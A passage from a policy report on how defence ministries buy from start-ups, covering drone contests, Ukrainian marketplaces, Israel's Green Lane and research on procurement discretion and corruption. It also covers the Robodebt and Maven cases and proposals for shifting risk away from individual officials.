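Beck's successor told Congress in May 2026 that fast contracts alone aren't enough to get technology into use at scale (West, 2026). The unit is now running the Drone Dominance Program, a contest with $1.1 billion for orders of small attack drones over 18 months. It has four rounds, about six months apart. Soldiers fly and score the drones, and the best firms get orders straight away.

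Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026) reports that 49 companies brought 79 kinds of drone to the June qualifying event for the programme's second round. Nineteen companies reached the final tests, where soldiers made 1,858 flights. All 11 models tested at long distance flew 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 percent of drones in the first round flew 10 kilometres (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). Some of the improvement may come from a stricter qualifying event. Still, unlike most British firms, a firm that does badly in March knows when it can try again and that there will be orders to win. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the top firms in the second round.

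Delivering the drones has been harder. The department wanted all the drones from the first round within four and a half months. After more than five months, 13,440 of 22,320 had arrived and only three of the 11 firms had finished, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). Harper puts the first round's orders higher, at about 30,000. Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of motors, batteries and chips, because American law stops the military from buying drones with Chinese parts. He adds that officials expected the shortage and hoped large orders would persuade other manufacturers to make the parts.

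Britain could afford a smaller version of the contest from the drone money in its investment plan, but most EU countries would have to share the cost. A small army running the contest alone might order a few hundred drones from each winner, too few to persuade anyone to open a battery factory. European firms can already seek larger orders in the US. Skycutter, a British-Ukrainian partnership, had the best score in the first American round and came fourth in the second round's long-distance contest.

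The contest is also easy to score, because it tests whether a drone reaches and hits its target. Soldiers could test a drone detector similarly by flying small drones at a base and counting how many it detected. It would be much harder to hold a contest for software that helps a headquarters make plans.

### Ukraine's marketplaces

After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's government let its forces use experimental weapons in battle before they had passed the usual longer procedure. Bruegel reports that this helped cut the time to get a new system to the front from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Two weeks may not be typical, but the change removed a step that had kept promising products from the soldiers who could judge them.

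The government then added money through its Brave1 programme, which gives grants of $11,000 for early ideas and up to $186,000 for products ready to make and test. It also runs competitions with grants of up to $2 million for products ready for the front. By April 2025 it had made 540 grants worth $50 million. The average grant, about $93,000, was less than a tenth of the cost of the drone start-up's whole contract, but a successful product goes into a catalogue from which the forces can order.

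That month it also opened Brave1 Market, where military units choose products and order them from manufacturers. Units can pay with points they earn in combat. In the marketplace's first year, units used points to order about 500,000 items worth $1 billion, or $2,000 each on average, according to Delo.ua's *За рік роботи маркетплейсу Brave1 Market військові замовили зброї на один мільярд*. Orders then grew quickly. Ukraine's state news agency, Укрінформ, reports in *Військові цьогоріч замовили понад 590 тисяч дронів на Brave1 Market* (2026) that units ordered over 590,000 drones in the first nine months of 2026.

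The defence ministry's procurement agency runs a second system, DOT-Chain Defence, which started in July 2025. Units choose products from a catalogue, and the agency handles the contracts and payments. The system delivered 1.2 million drones and other items worth 69.2 billion hryvnias in its first year, the ministry told Центр журналистских расследований, a Ukrainian centre for investigative journalism (*Более миллиона дронов получили военные за год из-за DOT-Chain Defence*, 2026). By November 2026 the totals had passed 1.5 million items and 100 billion hryvnias. The catalogue lists more than 1,800 products from 300 Ukrainian manufacturers, and products in stock arrive in eight days on average, according to h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026). The two systems' figures may overlap, so adding them could count some drones twice.

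Even in Ukraine, the agency buys only one in five of its drones through its marketplace and presumably orders most of the rest centrally. The marketplace lets units try and replace products quickly, while central orders may be better for large numbers of drones that already work.

The published figures come mostly from the bodies that run these systems, and they cover orders and delivery times but not how many of the products worked. Some new drones do badly at the front, as Helsing's reportedly did. A unit that gets a poor drone can order a different one next time, which corrects the mistake quickly, but soldiers may already have died because of it. Points also steer purchases towards equipment that earns more points. If they mainly reward confirmed hits, a unit earns nothing from a detector that warns it in time. With 1,800 products to choose from, neighbouring units may also end up with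 equipment that needs different batteries, training and repairs.

Much of this depends on the war. Manufacturers hold stock because they expect to sell it within weeks, and use at the front quickly shows whether a drone works. An air base in England has few hostile drones to detect, so even a good detector might go unproven there for years.

Some of Ukraine's approach would work in peacetime. A ministry could keep a catalogue of products already checked for safety and security, and give commanders a small budget to order from it. It could also run a new product alongside the old one before relying on it. The start-up's detector could monitor the air base for three months while the guards kept using their existing alarm, and the ministry could then compare the two records. This would give the ministry some of the early experience in use that Ukraine gained, without making the base depend on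 an unproven system.

A country at peace can also learn directly from the war in Ukraine. In February 2026, France's Defence Innovation Agency and Ukraine's Brave1 announced joint grants for start-ups in both countries, with the chance to test their products on the battlefield. Such tests would suit drones and jammers better than administrative software.

### Israel's fast lane

Israel's defence ministry has eased its ordinary contract terms for small firms through its Green Lane, which is open to start-ups and small companies with yearly revenue below $7.8 million. European buyers, by contrast, often set a minimum turnover. Firms in the Green Lane get a simpler pricing method, can keep their intellectual property, and don't need certification to international management standards for two years. The ministry pays those with ten staff or fewer within 30 days and doesn't ask them for guarantees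 on contracts that involve no physical delivery.

A separate programme, Innotal, looks for civilian technology that the army could use within six months. It gives each firm $63,000 to start with, the chance to run trials with soldiers, and advice from the ministry's research directorate.

Between October 2023 and September 2024 the ministry ordered $189 million of products from 86 start-ups and small companies, five times as much as the year before. The average was about $2.2 million per company, a little more than the British air-base contract. Bruegel reports that orders to start-ups since October 2023 have reached about $473 million, so the buying continued after the first year of the war.

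It is impossible to credit the Green Lane with the increase because the Gaza war began in October 2023, at the start of the year in which orders jumped. The ministry then had more money and more urgent needs, and would probably have bought more from almost every kind of supplier. The count also isn't limited to start-ups. A better test would be whether small firms' share of the ministry's orders rose, and whether firms that used the Green Lane did better than similar firms that didn't.

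The terms don't depend on a war or a large budget. A British ministry could promise to pay its smallest suppliers within 30 days of each month's work and let them keep their code. This would cost little, though it might bring in only a few new firms. Waiving certificates needs more care. A two-year delay is reasonable for a management-quality certificate, which mostly records how a firm documents its work, but a ministry shouldn't delay cyber-security checks on a firm that will handle data about its air bases.

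## When is caution justified, and who should carry the risk?

Cyber-security checks are worth keeping even for the smallest supplier, and so are the rules that stop officials from giving contracts to friends, party donors or anyone who bribes them. Many reforms that would help start-ups also give officials more freedom, for example to negotiate, invite the firms they like or skip a competition. Economists have measured how officials use such freedom, though mostly when they buy roads, buildings and everyday supplies.

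### What officials did with more freedom

In 2011 Hungary stopped requiring an open auction for goods and services expected to cost less than 25 million forints, then about $90,000. Buyers could invite as few as three firms instead. Szucs (*Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, 2017) studied about 51,000 contracts from 2009 to 2014. After the change, many more contracts were valued just under the limit and fewer just above it, so some buyers were evidently setting the value to avoid an auction. Buying by invitation raised prices by 6 to 8 percent and led buyers to choose contractors that were 10 to 12 percent less productive. Buyers used it more often when a bidder had ties to the governing party. The later version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (2024), reports the same pattern.

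Firms that won contracts just under the Hungarian limit were also smaller and younger than those that won just above it. A government that judged the reform by how many contracts went to young firms would have called it a success.

Giving buyers more freedom worked better in Italy. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) compares public works just above a value limit, where buyers almost always had to hold an open auction, with works just below it, where they could more easily choose whom to invite. Buyers with more freedom were more likely to hire the same firm repeatedly, but the works turned out no worse. According to the researchers' summary on the economics website VoxEU, firms hired again also finished faster. Repeat contracts can therefore reward good work, but they don't help start-ups that have never had the chance to do public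 work.

A second Italian study helps to explain why freedom led to favouritism in some places and not in others. *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2020) matched more than 200,000 tenders for public works to a confidential list of people under investigation for corruption. Firms linked to an investigation were no more likely to win when officials negotiated with invited firms than in open auctions. But when officials invited fewer firms than the law required, the chance that a linked firm would win rose by 1.9 percentage points, or 11 percent. An investigation isn't proof of guilt, and the list leaves out corrupt firms that nobody has noticed.

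Italy raised its limit for negotiated contracts from €300,000 to €1 million by 2011. The share of works bought this way grew from 10 percent in 2006 to 60 percent in 2012, and 83 percent of these negotiated contracts still had the required number of bidders. Decarolis and colleagues estimate that, as a result, firms under investigation won only 0.05 percent more often and delays fell by 14 percent.

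Their results are also relevant to the EU's proposed minimum weight for quality. Tenders that scored bids on more than price were 1 percentage point more likely to go to a firm under investigation, because evaluators have more room to favour a particular bidder when they score quality. But these tenders also had lower cost overruns, so the extra risk may well be worth taking.

Tightening procurement rules doesn't always remove favouritism. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) found that Czech construction contracts became cheaper when the government limited officials' discretion, except where the winner had political connections.

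The quality of the officials may matter more than the strictness of the law. For *Public Procurement in Law and Practice* (2022), Bosio, Djankov and colleagues asked more than 1,200 professionals how 187 countries would buy the same hypothetical $2.5 million road repair. Stricter laws went with better work in less educated countries, where the researchers assume officials are less capable, but if anything with worse work in better educated ones. They argue that a strict rule stops a corrupt official from excluding a good outsider, but also stops an honest one from excluding a cheap firm known for poor work.

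The difference between the two groups of countries was not statistically significant, so the pattern is only suggestive. The survey also assumed that the winning firm had worked for the buyer before, so it is a poor guide to buying from newcomers.

Governments also overpay for reasons other than bribery. *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, 2009) uses the arrival of a national purchasing agency to study why Italian public bodies overpaid for standard goods. Officials who are bad at buying have a reason to switch to the agency, but those who profit from high prices do not. On that reasoning, the paper attributes 83 percent of the estimated waste to poor buying. Central government paid at least 22 percent more than semi-autonomous agencies for equivalent goods.

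*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, that moved some decisions from supervisors to the officers. Prices fell by 9 percent with no loss of quality. The gain came where supervisors had been holding up approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses for good buying helped only where supervisors hadn't caused delays. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article on the experiment, recommends pairing this freedom with a rigorous audit after each purchase, and warns that the freedom might eventually attract dishonest people to the job.

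On this evidence, giving officials freedom works best when they still need several bids and somebody checks the results. An official who invites four detector firms to the air base, tests all their detectors and publishes the scores has plenty of freedom but little chance to favour a friend. A direct award removes one of these safeguards, the competing bids.

### When weak checks did harm

Government algorithms can do great harm even when no supplier has done anything wrong. From 2015 to 2019, Australia used an automated system called Robodebt to find people who had received too much in benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and assumed they had earned it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$750 a fortnight while claiming, and the government would demand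 money back.

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal, and government lawyers had warned about the method before the scheme began. The government ran the scheme itself, so tests of a bidder's turnover or past contracts would not have prevented the error. Checking the method against a few hundred real cases would have exposed it.

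Direct awards carry a different danger. In March 2020 NHS England hired Palantir, an American data software company, for £1 to help run a store of Covid data. That December it gave Palantir a two-year contract worth £23.5 million without an open competition. The news website openDemocracy sued, and the government promised to consult the public before extending the work beyond the pandemic. In November 2023 a group led by Palantir won a competition for a seven-year NHS contract worth £330 million.

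Speed was a reasonable priority in March 2020, and the later competition may have picked the best bid. But Palantir entered it with more than three years of experience with NHS data that its rivals lacked. The NHS could have limited that advantage by setting an end date at the start and giving rivals access to the same technical information. Palantir was new to this work, so the case also shows that a direct award can let a newcomer in and then make it the incumbent.

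The most serious recent case is the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, reports that it killed at least 157 people, most of them children. As of June, the US had not formally admitted causing the harm, but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby military base. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to US officials, the military relied on Palantir's AI-enabled Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in the campaign.

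The Pentagon has not published its review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. The headline goes further than these findings by mentioning only AI. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) adds that officials ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

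Both accounts could be true, because software that works as designed will still select the wrong building if its information is old. The software also leaves people less time to notice the mistake. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If 40 analysts divided 1,000 targets between them and each worked 12 hours, they would have about 29 minutes for each target.

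In March, weeks after the strike, the Pentagon made Maven a formal programme with long-term status, the move from trial to lasting use that most defence start-ups hope for. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticises the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit or a public account after grave civilian harm. A contract could include such a rule without delaying the original purchase. There is also little evidence that targeting AI protects civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no sign that early military AI reduced harm in US operations in Somalia.

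Palantir was an established company by 2026, so a preference for familiar suppliers would have favoured it. These cases instead call for caution about the data, the method and the people checking the output. A purchase needs more caution if a failure would take longer to notice or could not be undone. If a hospital's reminder software stops working, staff notice the missed appointments within days and can go back to telephoning patients. By contrast, Robodebt ran for years before the government stopped it, and nobody can undo a missile strike.

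### Moving the risk off one official

A ministry that signs about 2,400 contracts a year can offset one failure against many successes, but an official who makes three unusual purchases in a career can't. Several proposals would therefore move the risk from the person who signs to somebody better able to carry it. They address different parts of the problem. In the earlier air-base example, those parts were a product that fails, a supplier that collapses, a rival that sues and an official who gets the blame.

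| Proposal | Risk it shifts | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Staged contracts | Product failure | The supplier, which may not reach the next stage |
| Several firms at once | Product failure, supplier collapse | Taxpayers, through higher early costs |
| Judging purchases as a group | Blame | Taxpayers for the failures; senior managers answer for them |
| Reserved shares for small firms | Blame | Taxpayers if a better bid loses; larger firms lose sales |
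| Local budgets | Blame | The unit that buys and uses the product |
| Guarantees and insurance | Product failure, supplier collapse | A public fund or an insurer |
| Expert support centres | Legal challenge, blame | Central government |

### Staged contracts and several suppliers

Suppose the £1.5 million drone detector has a one-in-three chance of not working at the air base. If the ministry pays the full price regardless, it loses £500,000 on average. If it pays £150,000 for a trial and can then stop, it loses £50,000 on average. An official can also defend stopping after a trial more easily than cancelling a purchase, because stopping is a normal step in the contract.

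In *Innovation Procurement Competency Centres*, Shiraji recommends this kind of path from exploration to pilot to adoption, with clear evidence requirements at each stage. The main objection is that the supplier pays for the gaps between stages. If the firm spends £60,000 a month and officials take four months to approve the next stage, the wait costs it £240,000, more than the trial paid. British experience with trials suggests such waits are common. Fixing a decision date and setting aside money for the next stage in advance would shorten them.

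A contract can also share gains with the supplier. The expert panel that advised the European Commission wants buyers to accept improvements after the contract is signed and split the savings. If the start-up finds a way to cut £40,000 a year from the cost of retraining its detector, it could keep £20,000, whereas today it may have no reason to mention the idea.

Bruegel recommends that governments fund several firms to develop the same new technology. It cites the Nightfall missile, for which the British government chose three industry teams. Bruegel accepts that development would cost more, but expects competition to make up for this through lower prices later.

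The case for funding several firms to develop the same product depends on how much development costs. If each drone detector costs £500,000 to develop and has a 50 percent chance of working, funding three firms instead of one raises the chance of getting at least one that works from 50 to 87.5 percent. The extra £1 million is worth spending if a working detector is worth more than about £2.7 million. Paying for two extra designs would rarely make sense for a submarine reactor. The calculation assumes that the firms fail independently. If all three trained their models on the same recordings, their detectors may all miss the same new drone.

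Bruegel also wants framework agreements to include several suppliers, and suggests making this compulsory, at least for less specialised products. A second factory gives an army some protection if an enemy attacks the first or its production line breaks down. Bruegel acknowledges that the American figures supporting its case show only a correlation. The European Commission's panel says the existing EU mechanisms for using several suppliers are too complex, so a duty to use them would need simpler rules.

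Guaranteeing each supplier a first order would help, since a place on a framework brings no income by itself. For £1 million, the ministry could place a £200,000 order with each of five suppliers and learn how all five products perform in use. With guaranteed first orders, this recommendation is probably the most practical of Bruegel's four for software and small drones, because a second supplier adds little to the cost.

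### Judging purchases as a group

In the blame model described earlier, an incumbent's product was worth 9.5 on average and a newcomer's was worth 25 if it worked. An official who buys from one newcomer with a 60 percent chance of success has a 40 percent chance of getting nothing. An office that buys from ten such newcomers can expect six successes, worth 150 in total, compared with 95 from ten incumbents. The chance that the ten newcomers together are worth less than 95 is only about 5 percent. An auditor who reviewed the ten purchases as a group would usually judge them a success, even though reviewing each one separately would usually turn up about four failures.

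There is little direct evidence for this proposal to judge purchases as a group. The closest comes from the Air Force's open competitions, where officials made many $50,000 awards and could be wrong about most of them without serious loss. Nobody has tested whether judging purchases this way changes what officials buy, but the Chilean audit study at least shows that officials respond to how auditors count errors.

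Averaging can also hide careless buying. A manager could excuse any failure by pointing to the rest of the group, and might add safe purchases to raise the average. The office would need to name the group and its target in advance, and auditors could check a few purchases at random for favouritism. Purchases that could injure people or wrongly cut off their benefits don't belong in such a group, because good results from other purchases don't help the people harmed.

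### Reserved shares for small firms

Bruegel wants innovative firms to take part in defence purchases earlier, through bodies such as the Defense Innovation Unit and the German centre at Erding. It doubts that contact alone would bring orders, because agencies would still find large companies safer and easier to buy from. Bruegel therefore suggests that national parliaments set minimum levels of buying from SMEs, because the agencies have no incentive to do so.

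A legal minimum share of procurement for small firms would help an official justify choosing an unknown firm. It would also take some contracts from firms with better bids, and taxpayers would bear the cost. The evidence for quotas is weak. In the US, small firms receive nearly 20 percent of the Air Force's procurement and about 12 percent of the Navy's, and Bruegel links the Air Force's figure to its open research competitions. But the Navy also buys submarines and aircraft carriers, which small firms can't build. Bruegel also cites a finding that firms with awards from the US small-business research programme make up about a third of all companies doing research for the Pentagon, yet receive 11 percent of its research money. It seems easier to bring small firms into defence research than to give them much of the budget.

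A British minimum would also strain the ministry's buying teams. Raising SMEs' direct share from 3.8 to 10 percent would require another £2.1 billion a year in direct spending. At the recent average of £1.7 million per SME contract, that means about 1,240 extra contracts a year, over twice as many as SMEs won in 2024/25. Because the teams are short of staff, they might meet the minimum by giving a few big contracts to large SMEs they already know.

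A quota for small firms doesn't reserve anything for new ones. The younger and smaller firms that won contracts in Hungary were less productive, and some had political connections. The European Commission's panel instead proposes a target based on what is bought, with 20 percent of public procurement going to innovation (17 percent to new products and 3 percent to research). That would fit start-ups better, but buyers could meet it by labelling purchases generously, as they can with the British target for novel technology. A small share reserved for first-time suppliers would be harder to game.

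### Local budgets for commanders

Bruegel's last recommendation is that governments build an online marketplace and give commanders limited budgets to order from it. Bruegel suggests that ships' captains could then fill gaps left by the central agency, such as the missing drones on Germany's K130 corvettes.

The people who suffer if the product is bad would make the decision, so they would have good reason to choose carefully. Giving 200 commanders £50,000 each would cost £10 million, or about 0.03 percent of what the Ministry of Defence spends with UK industry. Ukraine's marketplaces show that units will use such a system, and the Punjab experiment showed that officers pay lower prices when a slow supervisor has less control over their purchases. Neither is much evidence of how well a peacetime army would choose equipment that it hardly ever uses.

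The main objection, which also applies to Ukraine's marketplaces, is that units end up with incompatible equipment. A captain could sensibly buy a hand-launched drone that works with a tablet, but not one that has to connect to the ship's radar and weapons. A marketplace should therefore list only products that can run on their own.

Any spending limit also invites the behaviour Szucs found in Hungary. If many orders came to £49,000 under a £50,000 limit, the ministry would know that commanders were splitting larger purchases. This check would cost little and wouldn't require approval before each order.

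### Guarantees and insurance

A public fund could repay part of the price when a new product fails. If a country made 100 such purchases a year at £200,000 each and 30 failed, repaying half the price of those 30 would cost £3 million a year, or 15 percent of total spending. The buyer should always bear part of the loss, because a fund that repaid everything would remove the buyer's reason to test the product first.

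Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, helps public bodies buy innovative products and pays its share whether or not the product works. Its innovation procurement programme covers up to €40,000 of outside advice on preparing a purchase and up to half of the innovative part of the contract. If a hospital buys a €400,000 system of which €200,000 is new development, the programme can pay €100,000. An Schrijvers, who works on the programme, told Shiraji that sharing the risk often persuades managers to go ahead. The programme has supported more than 130 projects and about 75 open consultations with suppliers. These figures show demand for the funding but don't measure how many of the products worked.

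Guarantees could also protect a buyer that pays a young firm in advance. If the ministry advances £300,000 and asks for a bank guarantee, the bank may want the whole sum as a deposit. If the state covered 80 percent of the bank's risk, the bank might accept a £60,000 deposit, and the firm could spend the rest on the work. The state would lose money whenever a firm failed, and banks might seek cover only for their weakest customers.

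Private insurers would probably struggle to price the failure of an AI product that has no track record. An insurance payment also does little for the official who bought the product and may still be reprimanded, and it can't undo the harm from a mistaken arrest or a missed attack.

### Expert support centres

Fear of lawsuits is hard to insure against, but an experienced adviser can make a lawsuit less likely to succeed. Several European countries, including Austria, Germany and Portugal, have centres that help public buyers with innovative purchases. In the US, the Department of Homeland Security's Procurement Innovation Lab coaches teams while they run a real competition. Sissel Kristin Hoel of Norway's public management agency told Shiraji that her team's first aim was just to tell buyers that they may legally talk to suppliers.

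Shiraji concludes that training and guidance alone aren't enough, and that coaching teams on live purchases works better because it changes what they do next time. Shiraji's report credits centres that provide this coaching with faster awards and more participation by small firms. It calls for the UK to properly fund its own Innovation Procurement Empowerment Centre, which the report's publisher, Connected Places Catapult, hosts. Uyarra and CSIS also see a shortage of skills as a main obstacle, so the case for outside help doesn't rest on this report alone.

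A coach can't create a budget for the product or overrule a manager who refuses to sign. The coach also carries none of the blame if the purchase goes wrong, unless the centre signs off the procedure and its parent department agrees to pay any damages. This arrangement would properly shift the legal risk, but it would also make the centre more cautious about which purchases it supports.

The cost of coaching matters most for small contracts. If a coach costs £80,000 a year and supports eight purchases, the support costs £10,000 per purchase. That is under 1 percent of the drone start-up's £1.5 million contract but a fifth of a £50,000 trial, so a centre that has to charge buyers for its help would be too expensive for many young firms' first sales.
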